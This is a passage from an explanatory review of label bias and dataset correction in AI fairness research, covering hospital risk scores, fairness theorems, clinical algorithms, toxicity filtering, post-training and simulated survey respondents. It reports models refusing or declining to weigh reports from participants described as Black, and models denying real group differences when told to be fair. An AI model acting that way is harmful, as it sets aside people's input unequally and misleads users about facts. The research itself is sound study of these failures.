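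The researchers did train new models, identical except for what they predicted. The results for the patients with the top 3% of scores were:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

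Changing the model's target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether the correction reduced accuracy depends on which group the hospital wanted to find. A finance department budgeting for next year would still want the cost model.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. In one comparison, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined cost with health cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

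Hellström and colleagues use the term *specification bias* for a fault in the choice of what a model predicts. Here the fault was using billing records as a measure of illness. The records were accurate, so checking them for errors would not have revealed it.

### When a fairness rule recovers the truth

The hospital researchers knew what was wrong with their target, but a developer may suspect that labels are biased without knowing which ones. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that the developer can sometimes still find the right model by applying a fairness rule.

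In another version of the training programme example, the assessors make their errors at random. The model cannot distinguish between qualified applicants in the same group, or between unqualified ones, but it can use a different rule for each group. If the assessors wrongly fail 20 of the 50 qualified minority applicants, the other 30 still have a "qualified" label. A model that agrees with the records as often as possible therefore accepts all 50, and the errors do no harm. But if the assessors wrongly fail 30, only 20 of the 50 have a "qualified" label, and such a model rejects all 50.

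*Equal opportunity* requires a model to accept the same share of the people labelled as qualified in each group. Under this rule, a model that rejects all the minority applicants must also reject all the majority applicants, so it disagrees with 70 records, those of the 20 minority and 50 majority applicants labelled as qualified. A model that accepts all 100 qualified people disagrees with only the 30 false labels. The model with the fewest disagreements is now the correct one, and the developer does not have to identify any of the false labels to find it.

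Blum and Stangl showed that, when mislabelling is the only fault in the data, this works whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is the minority's share of the population, η is the share of people whom even the best possible model gets wrong, and ν is the share of qualified minority members with a false label. In the example, r is 0.5, η is 0 and ν is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4 and the rule succeeds. If the minority makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best model gets fewer than a third of people wrong, the rule succeeds for any ν below 1, because the majority's clean records offset the minority's false labels.

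The proof relies on demanding assumptions. The groups must have equal true shares of qualified people, and the best model must make errors at the same rate in both. The majority's labels must be right, the assessors must have failed qualified minority members at random, and the data must be unlimited. In the case of the distrusted college, the failures were not random. A model that reproduces that file accepts every applicant recorded as qualified in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity perfectly and still rejects the same 20 people.

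Unlike equal opportunity, *equalized odds* also requires a model to accept the same share of people recorded as unqualified in each group. That rules out the correct model, which accepts the mislabelled minority applicants. Blum and Stangl also dismissed *demographic parity*, which requires equal acceptance rates. If half of the 50 qualified minority applicants were missing from the file, only a third of those left would be qualified, and a model forced to match the majority's rate of one half would make mistakes. But Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, found conditions under which demographic parity also recovers the best model. It does so when 30 labels are false and nobody is missing, because the groups' true rates are equal. They also extended the result for equal opportunity to cases in which some people are harder to judge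 than others.

Reweighing can have the same effect if mislabelling is the only fault. The developer gives a weight of 4 to each minority applicant recorded as qualified, so that the 20 of them count as 80 and balance the 80 recorded as unqualified. The minority's labels are then split evenly, like the majority's. The majority's rate is the target because its records are the reliable ones.

The method fails when some people are also missing from the file. For example, a minority group might have 80 people, of whom 20 are qualified. If assessors mislabel 10 of the 20 as unqualified, and two-thirds of the 60 unqualified people are missing from the file, the file contains 40 people, 10 of them recorded as qualified. The recorded share is 25%, the same as the true share, so reweighing changes nothing and half of the qualified people keep their false labels.

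### The trade-off between fairness and accuracy

A fairer model can be more accurate when the recorded outcomes are biased. In the training-programme table, every model with equal rates loses 10 points of accuracy measured against the records, but one of them, the model that accepts everyone qualified, gains 10 points of true accuracy. Researchers have often written as if a fairer model must be less accurate, and Kamiran and Calders's theorem seems to imply this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues more generally that recognising bias in the recorded outcomes helps to resolve this illusory tension.

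Recent experiments support this, though one of the clearest is about gender. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with an admissions score between 4 and 20. They treated these scores as accurate, made biased copies by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting b from women's, and trained models on the copies.

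The models read the applications as embeddings, which revealed an applicant's gender almost perfectly even though the gender field was gone. As a result, a model scored the male version of an application above the female version by roughly

2 × b × 0.91

points, apart from a small bias that was there from the start. The 0.91 measures how strongly changing the names, pronouns and similar cues changed the model's guess about gender. When b reached 2.5, almost no women remained in the top fifth, and the true quality of the selected class had fallen because less qualified men had replaced more qualified women.

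Isley and colleagues then had a language model score each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. Models that used only these criteria predicted the biased scores less accurately than the other models did, and the true scores more accurately. They also admitted more women. A method that removed gender information from the embeddings moved admissions towards parity but selected a weaker class, because it ignored real differences between the men and women who had applied. The criteria included the applicant's major, so the quality of the class selected with them fell when the researchers simulated assessors who favoured economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men.

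Property taxes provide evidence on a much larger scale. American counties tax homes on their estimated value, which tends to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. This costs non-white Americans more, because they are more likely to own cheaper homes. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, compared estimates with the prices of 26 million homes sold between 2018 and 2023. Counties with more accurate estimates also had fairer ones. In simulations, giving a model more information about each property usually made it more accurate, and when it did, the tax almost always became fairer. Adding census data about the neighbourhood could improve accuracy and fairness in hundreds of counties.

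The cause here is mostly a lack of data, since a model with little information about a home estimates its value as close to the average. But assessors have also falsified values. Smith and colleagues recall that after Black residents of Edwards, Mississippi, organised boycotts in 1966, the local assessor raised the values of Black-owned homes by ten times as much as those of white-owned homes. The study's main measure of fairness compares cheap homes with expensive ones, so it supports the conclusion about race less directly.

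Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of different faults in seven datasets, four of them divided by ethnicity or skin type. They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of their good outcomes to bad ones, then tested the models on unaltered data. False labels did more harm than missing people, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group. However, the unaltered data still contained any bias they had originally, and one dataset relies on records of reoffending, which share the problems of arrest data.

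False labels in one group's data harm that group more when the model can easily tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a medical imaging experiment in which researchers mislabelled 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy. Where models could not easily distinguish the groups, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models learned from the other group's correct labels. As the groups became easier to distinguish, the mislabelled group suffered more. A related study of breast scans, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), reports that choosing a model's cutoff with biased labels can hurt one group or all of them. The groups in that study differed in scanning equipment, and the researchers leave open whether the result extends to social groups.

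The supposed trade-off has become a political dispute in the United States. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objected in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. It says the FTC claims that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate, and it replies that removing bias makes systems more accurate. Both claims are too broad, since the hospital program is a counterexample to the first and the second is false when a recorded difference is real.

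### Real differences and missing information

Suppose the training programme's file was right, and 50 of 100 majority applicants and 30 of 100 minority applicants were qualified. Relabelling both groups to 40% would mark ten qualified majority applicants as rejected and ten unqualified minority applicants as accepted, adding 20 false labels to a file that had none. Any argument for closing the gap would then have to be a moral one.

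In medicine, deleting the race column from the data can make predictions less accurate and leave a minority worse off. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black, to see who developed colorectal cancer within ten years. Doctors use a family history of the disease as a warning sign. White participants who reported one had 74% higher odds of cancer than those who didn't. For Black participants, a reported family history made no difference to the odds.

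The likely reason is poor records. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants, even though Black participants had more cancer. Black participants were also more likely to say they didn't know. The lack of a reported family history was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for Black participants than for white participants. A model without race as an input gave it the same weight for everyone, so it underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk.

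Zink and colleagues built a second model that took race into account and gave family history a different weight for each group. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1% under the race-blind model. A hospital that screened by the race-blind model would have offered fewer Black patients a test. Overall accuracy rose only slightly. Given one person who developed cancer and one who didn't, the race-blind model assigned the higher risk to the person who developed cancer 60.6% of the time, and the new model did so 61.3% of the time.

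Other adjustments for race have done harm. Doctors estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a formula that raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle and so produced more creatinine. If a hospital put patients on a transplant list when their result fell to 20, a Black patient with an unadjusted result of 18 would have scored about 21 and had to wait. The adjustment delayed diagnoses and transplants. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that medical societies have been removing race from such formulas, including those for lung-function tests.

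The cancer model and the kidney formula both use race, but on different evidence. Zink and colleagues checked the cancer model's predictions against cancers that people later developed, and repeated the analysis with other ways of recording cancer. The kidney formula was based partly on a conjecture about muscle.

Whether a model should use race also depends on whether the fault is in an input or in the outcome. In the cancer study, the fault was in an input, the poor records, and the model needed race to adjust for them. If the fault is in the outcome, race helps the model learn the prejudice, as gender did in the admissions experiment. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help when a model is trained on a biased label.

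### How to check a dataset

Analysis of the training programme's file cannot show whether its 20-point gap is real, because the file would be the same whether the assessors were right or wrong about the 20 applicants. Finding out requires evidence from outside the file, and the cases above suggest a procedure.

1. Write down what the model is supposed to estimate, and compare it with what the file records. The hospitals wanted to know who was sick and had a record of who was expensive.
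2. Find a measure of that trait which the people who made the records did not control. Sale prices do this for tax assessments, blood tests for medical bills, and a skills test for assessors' ratings.
3. Compare people from different groups who have the *same* record or score. If one group does better on the independent measure, the records understate it.
4. Do the same for important inputs, by checking whether each one predicts the independent measure equally well in every group.

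For the training programme, this means giving a skills test to applicants the assessors failed. If none of the 50 majority applicants pass but 20 of the 70 minority applicants do, the assessors held the minority to a stricter standard. If almost nobody in either group passes, they probably didn't. Testing some of the applicants they accepted would show whether they were also too lenient with one group.

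| Result of the check | Likely situation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same record differ by group | Label bias | Replace the target or fix the false labels |
| They match, and the independent measure shows the same gap | A real difference, perhaps from past injustice | Closing the gap lowers descriptive accuracy and needs a moral reason |
| An input works well for one group only | Uneven data quality | Collect better data, or let the model treat the input differently by group |

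The independent measure needs scrutiny too. A count of diagnosed illnesses misses people who rarely see a doctor, which is one reason the hospital study also used laboratory results. A sale price can reflect discrimination by buyers. It is still the right measure for a property tax, because the law taxes market value, but it is a poor measure of what a house would sell for in a fair society.

The evidence often exists for only some people. A bank learns whether the applicants it approved repaid, but not whether the ones it rejected would have. It could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject and see whether they repay. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* points out that collecting such outcomes can be expensive or unethical. It would be wrong, for example, to leave sick patients untreated to find out whether a model was right about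 them.

Some methods check the dataset itself for warning signs. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile", a set of measurements that developers can make without outside information. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) covers images in which annotators have outlined an object, such as a patch of diseased skin. Parikh and colleagues train a model on part of the data, use it on the rest, and count how often its confident predictions disagree with the annotators' outlines for each group. A higher count for darker skin suggests that annotators outlined those images differently. They caution that without verified outlines, the disagreement may come from the model's own errors. The method can also miss a consistent prejudice. If a model had learned to reject everyone from the distrusted college, its predictions would match the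 assessors' decisions, and the comparison would not reveal the prejudice.

Without independent evidence, a developer has to assume either that the records are accurate or that the groups are equal. Friedler and colleagues call these two assumptions worldviews. The safest course is to use the model only to predict the kind of decision the records contain, such as how these assessors are likely to treat the next applicant from the distrusted college.

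If the programme has to choose applicants anyway, it can compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose 20 new minority applicants come from the distrusted college and are otherwise as strong as those the assessors accepted. If the records are wrong and the programme follows them, it rejects 20 qualified people. If the records are right and the programme overrides them, it accepts 20 unqualified people. Let p be the probability that the records are wrong, and suppose the programme considers a wrongful rejection twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance. It should then override the records if

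2 × 20 × p > 20 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above one third. The programme still has to estimate p, and giving even a few of the 20 a skills test would improve the estimate.

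## Whether corrected models stop recognising discrimination

Developers correct a dataset so that a model will stop discriminating, but they may still want it to recognise discrimination by others. A program that screens messages has to pick out the racist ones, and an AI legal assistant has to know when the law lets an employer consider religion. Researchers can calculate what a correction hides in a table of loans or hiring decisions, but they need experiments to find out what a language model loses, because it learns about discrimination from millions of documents.

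The closest experiments deal with toxic text, which includes insults, threats and obscenity as well as attacks on minorities. Developers filter it out mainly to stop models from producing it. This filtering counts as a dataset correction only insofar as it also aims to reduce bias against a group, and it misses a lot of racism that is politely worded.

### Filters that removed minorities' writing

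The list of banned words that Bender and colleagues criticised was used to clean C4, a widely used collection of English web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list and sorted a sample of 100,000 excluded pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

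They also estimated which variety of English each page was written in, using a program trained on 60 million tweets. The filter had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of pages in the filtered collection. Its share before filtering, calculated from these rates, was only about 0.11%, so it was already scarce before the filter reduced it further.

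Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to work poorly on text by and about minorities, but they did not train any to check. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, but they studied toxicity rather than dialect. They used an automatic service to score each document's toxicity, removed documents above various cutoffs, and trained a separate model on each version of the data. They then trained each model further on labelled examples of hateful text and tested how well it identified new examples.

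The models trained on data most heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic text, but they were the worst at identifying it. Further training on labelled examples did not make up for what the filter had removed. The best detector was trained on data without the 8% of documents that had the lowest toxicity scores. Dataset size can't explain the whole pattern, because a filter for writing quality removed more than half the documents and still improved detection.

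Both studies are now dated. The models in the second had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, and developers have since changed their filters. But the second study showed that removing hateful text from training data can weaken a model's ability to detect such text.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer might do better to add toxic text to the training data and suppress its effects later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of text from C4. They then added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, in steps of five percentage points from 0% to 25%. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity.

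Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic by *steering*, which shifts some of a model's internal numbers while it writes. A network represents more concepts than it has separate directions for, so concepts overlap. If it was trained on few toxic examples, its direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with unrelated concepts, and steering against that direction damages those concepts too. In a toy network, they found that a concept overlapped less with others as its share of the training data grew.

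The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 for text that the models wrote in response to prompts about 13 groups, including ethnic minorities.

| Strength of steering | C4 only | With 10% text from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Weak steering barely affected the second model's ability to predict ordinary text, but strong steering harmed it considerably. When more than 10% of the training data was 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again. Post-training on pairs of better and worse answers, a common method, also worked better on the model with 10% 4chan text, with a score of 27.5 compared with 38.9. Post-training on example answers made little difference, at 37.6 compared with 39.3.

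These results support Goldberg's proposal to leave offensive language in the data and control it in each product. They also show the danger of relying on controls that other people can remove. Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was the more toxic of the two, and someone who downloaded it could switch the steering off.

Toxicity is also different from racial bias, since a courteous reference letter that underrates a Black applicant would get a low toxicity score. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other properties, and did not test methods such as swapping group terms or reweighing records.

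### Post-training and the colour black

Experiments on post-training can show whether teaching a model to avoid prejudice also makes it less attentive to race, though not what a corrected dataset does to a model, because correcting a dataset is a different intervention.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3 70B that had learned from the same text, only one of which had gone through post-training. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in two styles. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that "black" is related to, say, "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the same words itself. Other prompts used words for pleasant or unpleasant traits, or for guilt or innocence.

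| Test | Unbiased result | Without post-training | With post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype (explicit) | 0% | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word (implicit) | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training nearly stopped the model from endorsing the stereotype, but it also made the model produce the same association far more often when nobody asked about it directly.

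To find out why, Sun and colleagues examined the smaller 8B version. They took the internal numbers it produced for "black" and "white" in an implicit prompt and inserted them into a new question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The answer shifted towards colour with numbers from the post-trained model, but leaned slightly towards race with numbers from the version without post-training. Sun and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model careful about race, but that this caution is not triggered when the model processes "black" as a colour. They compare this to *colour-blindness* in people, the habit of avoiding any mention of race to seem fair.

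The researchers tested the explanation by making the 8B model process the words as racial terms. Replacing its internal numbers with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut its biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early stages of processing. Training the model on 431 extra examples, including text about discrimination, cut the figure further, to 42.4%. One example said that Black and white employees often experience workplace ethics policies differently because of uneven enforcement and corporate bias.

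The extra training also reduced explicit bias, which had been 61.1% in this smaller model. Changing only the early layers of the network lowered it to 11.5%. Changing all the layers lowered it to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a proper answer 16.8% of the time.

The word "black" makes these results hard to interpret, because a revolver often is black and English has long used the colour for bad things. When the prompt said that it was about colours, the post-trained 70B model chose the negative pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same as before. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake, it did so 38.5% of the time, which is less than chance. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial, which is a reasonable standard for judging how a text comes across. But the results with names suggest that the model would not necessarily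 treat a Black person worse. The experiment is better evidence that post-training can make a model overlook race in an ambiguous sentence.

### Reports that a model sets aside

A model may also recognise a person's race and respond by ignoring what the person says. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* with a game about two urns. One urn contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees a chip from one of them and must judge which urn it came from. Another participant draws a second chip from the same urn and reports its colour, but the model can't check the report.

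The model has to state how likely the participant is to report the colour correctly. If the red urn is 80% red, the blue urn is 20% red and the participant is right 80% of the time, then the chance of a report of "red" is

- from the red urn: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68
- from the blue urn: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

Someone who began with even odds should therefore become 68% confident in the red urn after hearing "red". But if the participant is right only half the time, both chances are 0.5 and the report gives no information about the urn. A model that puts the participant's reliability at exactly 0.5 ignores the report, which Arnold and colleagues call declining to assess the participant. They think this is a separate decision from mild distrust, because the models often answered 0.5 and almost never gave a figure between 0.5 and 0.6.

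The researchers kept the chips and reports the same and changed only the description of the participant, for example from "a white male professor" to "a Black male professor". They tested ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest gap came from the smaller of two OpenAI models, set to reason at length:

| | Black-described | White-described |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the model declined | 46% | 9% |
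| Average trust when it did not decline | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Trust lost by declining | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Average trust over all sessions | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The third row is the share of sessions in which the model declined, multiplied by the distance between its usual trust and 0.5. For participants described as Black, this is 0.46 × (0.85 − 0.5) = 0.16.

Ordinary audits miss much of this harm. Auditors often drop refusals from their data, and if they did so here, they would see only the second row and conclude that the model slightly favoured Black participants. Averaging over all sessions gives a gap of 0.09, which is still smaller than the 0.13 lost by declining, because extra trust in the remaining sessions offsets part of the loss. For male professors, the average showed no gap at all. Trust averaged 0.77 for both the Black and the white professor, although the model declined in 27% of sessions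 with the Black professor and 10% with the white one.

Not every model showed this pattern. Claude Opus 5 never declined anyone, and the larger OpenAI model declined participants described as white more often than those described as Black. The reasons given also depended on wording. When the smaller OpenAI model declined "a Black participant", it often cited race as a protected trait. In Spanish, the models cited race as a protected trait for "afrodescendiente" but never for "negro", the ordinary translation of "Black".

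Telling the smaller OpenAI model to be fair by treating the description as irrelevant made it refuse more participants. It declined between 63% and 93% of every group, including participants with no description. A warning that reports were sometimes inaccurate also increased refusals, and it widened the gap between Black-described and white-described participants from 21 percentage points to 35.

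Scoring the models against what really happened worked much better. Each session now lasted twelve rounds with the same participant, and the model received a score for each round:

score = 1 − (stated trust − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. Always answering 0.5 earns 0.75 per round. If 80% of the reports are true, answering 0.8 earns 0.84 on average, so declining earns less. After each round, the model was also told whether the report was true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black-described and white-described participants with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. Scoring without revealing the truth did not work as a substitute, and led the smaller OpenAI model to decline in at least 97% of first rounds.

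The remedy depends on learning the truth quickly, which is possible in a chip game but not in most real decisions. An employee who complains of racial discrimination usually has to mention their race, and an investigation can take months. If a model that sorted such complaints behaved like the smaller OpenAI model, it would set aside more of the complaints that most need to be read. Arnold and colleagues did not test complaints. They attribute the refusals to post-training, but they tested only finished products, so their experiment can't rule out other causes.

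### Treating groups differently when they differ

Much research on fairness assumes that a fair model gives the same answer whichever group a question mentions. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of test questions and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They argue that a model also needs *difference awareness*, the ability to treat groups differently when facts, law or a stated moral view call for it.

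The researchers' own test has 16,000 questions in eight sets. Half the sets are descriptive, meaning their answers depend on facts. One question is whether white or Black workers were overrepresented among American social service assistants in 2020, and the right answer is Black workers. Another is whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, which American law allows. The other half are normative, meaning their answers depend on values that the researchers state. In one of these sets, for example, assuming that a Muslim is a terrorist counts as more harmful than assuming the same of an atheist.

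Each set has 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they don't. Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the first kind and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the second. Wang, Phan and colleagues would give it two scores:

- difference awareness = 600 / 1,000 = 0.6
- contextual awareness = 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75

A model that always answers that the groups are equal gets 0 on the first score. The second score prevents a model from doing well by always answering that they differ.

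The researchers tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had near-perfect scores on popular fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on this one. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. The researchers suspect post-training matters more for difference awareness, though they did not compare models with and without post-training.

They also added instructions that developers use to reduce bias, such as asking for an unbiased answer that does not rely on stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. In the clearest example, a model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it said that neither sex was. The model still contained the fact, since it had just given the correct answer, but the instruction stopped it from doing so again. Prompts that encouraged the model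 to notice differences led it to report some that did not exist.

These models are now out of date, and the scores combine questions about race with questions about sex, religion and disability. The test is still useful for dataset correction because anyone can check the answers to its factual questions. A developer could ask a corrected model and its uncorrected version the questions about occupations, then count the real disparities that appear only in the uncorrected model's answers.

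### Forecasting prejudiced employers

To forecast discrimination, a model must be able to predict what prejudiced people will do. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 language models choose between job candidates in 177 American occupations. In earlier experiments with human employers, Black candidates had received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white candidates. Post-trained models favoured Black candidates by 9%. If employers respond to 100 of every 1,000 white applicants, they respond to about 68 of every 1,000 similar Black applicants, but a forecast based on the models' choices would be 109.

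The researchers also compared ten models before and after post-training, which made the advantage for Black candidates about five times as large. But the reported figures imply an advantage of about 2% before post-training, so the earlier versions did not reproduce employers' prejudice either. Candidates' qualifications also had almost no effect on those versions' choices. Post-training therefore did not erase an accurate picture of how employers behave, at least not one that showed in the models' choices.

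The task also limits what the result can show, because it required the models to choose candidates but not to predict what a typical employer would do. A model that treats Black applicants well might still correctly predict that many employers won't, just as a fair-minded manager can know that a colleague is prejudiced.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers give a model a description of a person, including details such as age, ethnicity and education, and ask it to answer a survey as that person would. If post-training makes models reluctant to express prejudice, these simulated surveys should show less prejudice than real ones.

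Evidence from 2025 and 2026 only partly supports this idea. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared simulated answers with those of the real people the models were meant to imitate. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, simulated respondents were more welcoming than real ones, by 0.56 standard deviations with GPT-5-mini and 0.19 with Gemini. On whether immigrants make the country a better place, GPT-5-mini's answers were again too positive, by 0.73 standard deviations, but Gemini's were too negative, by 0.27.

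Other models have exaggerated hostility. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which respondents simulated by GPT-3.5 overstated hostility between parties and between races about sevenfold. GPT-3.5 is several years old, but newer models can also produce stereotypes. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had models rate speakers of Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed among young people of many ethnic backgrounds. Most models gave stereotypical ratings, especially about social class, but one, Qwen3-30B, went against the stereotype on five of six traits.

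Whether a language model reproduces human gender bias can depend on the model. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had 748 people form small groups and elect leaders for a survival task. When participants could see each other's names and genders, they elected men 64% of the time, although men did no better at the task. The researchers then gave language models the same profiles and discussions and had them vote. Gemini and GPT reproduced much of the human bias. Claude mostly picked the most capable candidate, so it chose better leaders but simulated the human vote less accurately. The study tested small models from early 2025.

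Many simulations also misrepresent how ethnic groups differ from one another. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared eight models with 15 rounds of American surveys. When given several facts about a person, the models usually answered as if they had only one. Race and religion influenced real people's opinions most, but the models ignored them most consistently. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), six of eleven models reversed a real difference between ethnic groups, making respondents of Mexican origin less likely than those of English origin to say that American ancestry matters for being truly American.

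Errors like these could hide discrimination or make it appear where there is none. If a model ignores race, Black and white respondents may appear to have had the same experience with the police, and a researcher might conclude that the police treat them alike. The Pew Research Center, which conducts many of the best-known American surveys, has found that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. It uses these estimates only for experiments, not in its published results.

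It is also unclear how much post-training contributes. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, removed three models' tendency to refuse requests and repeated a Taiwanese political survey. The effect varied greatly between model families. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research showing that models describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they reproduce it by imitating members. Someone studying prejudice could therefore ask a model what share of people would object to a neighbour of another race, instead of asking it to play 1,000 of those people, but would still need to check the answer against a real survey.

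### A direct test of dataset correction

None of these studies trained a model on data corrected for racial bias and then checked whether it still recognised discrimination. Qian and colleagues' work on rewriting text already compared a corrected language model with an uncorrected one, so the materials for such a test exist. A researcher could give both models descriptions of landlords turning tenants away and ask which cases involved discrimination, then ask the models to estimate real disparities in jobs or lending and predict how employers responded in past hiring experiments. The researcher would have to test both models before any post-training or after the same post-training, and report refusals separately from wrong answers.

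Whether a corrected model still recognises discrimination probably depends on how the data was corrected. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 sentences about banks unfairly refusing loans, 900 about Black borrowers and 100 about white borrowers. If a developer adds a copy of every sentence with the groups swapped, the new collection has 1,000 sentences about each group. A model trained on it sees twice as many examples of unfair lending and might recognise a new case just as well as before. But it can no longer learn from these sentences that most of the victims were Black.

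A toxicity filter might remove many examples of racist abuse from the training data but leave the census tables and news reports that show who earns less or gets fewer loans. The corrected model could then be poor at spotting an insult but still give the correct figures on income and lending.

A model's lost facts are easier to restore than its lost skills. Wang, Phan and colleagues suggest that a system could look up documents before answering factual questions. A corrected model connected to lending records could then report that Black applicants were refused more often, even if the correction had removed this pattern from its training data, as long as nobody had corrected the records too.

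## How pictures of groups affect the people who see them

Most people who see a picture of a doctor or a chief executive never look up who does those jobs. Some critics fear that uncorrected pictures make viewers more prejudiced, while others, such as Silk, fear that corrected pictures make viewers think an injustice has ended. Researchers can test both predictions by showing people different pictures and asking what they believe afterwards. Most of these experiments are about gender, and the ones about race mainly use magazine covers, film posters and advertisements.

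### What a search for "CEO" should show

The University of Washington (2015) reported that women made up 11% of the people in Google's image results for "CEO", although 27% of American chief executives were women. The figures come from research by Kay, Matuszek and Munson. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), their paper, describes three policies a search engine could follow, without recommending one: keep or exaggerate the stereotype, match labour statistics, or move towards equal numbers of men and women.

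Matching the statistics is hard because someone has to decide which chief executives count. The 27% figure covers organisations of all sizes, while Silk's figure of about 10% covers only the Fortune 500. Results with 27% women would be accurate for American chief executives in general but would overstate women's share of Fortune 500 chief executives nearly threefold.

Equal representation is an unclear goal for ethnic groups. Men and women each make up about half the population, so a 50–50 split is both equal and proportional. But if a minority is 10% of the population, showing it as often as everyone else combined would give it five times its share, while proportional results would show it in one of every ten pictures. A company that promises "balanced" pictures could mean either equal or proportional numbers.

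Accurate proportions can also look like exclusion when someone sees only a few pictures. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026), a benchmark for image models, estimates indirectly that 6% of American physicians have dark skin. If a generator matched that figure over thousands of requests, a set of four pictures of doctors would still have a 78% chance (0.94⁴) of including no one with dark skin. This is a reason to exceed the real share in small sets.

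*Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) compared the people shown in job advertisements with the people who do those jobs. Of 15 advertisers, eight showed Black people more often than their share of those jobs, and one showed them less often. Twelve showed white people less often than their share, and none showed them more often. People may read a job advertisement as a statement about who is welcome to apply, but they are more likely to take search results as a sample of the world.

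### Pictures that exaggerate the statistics

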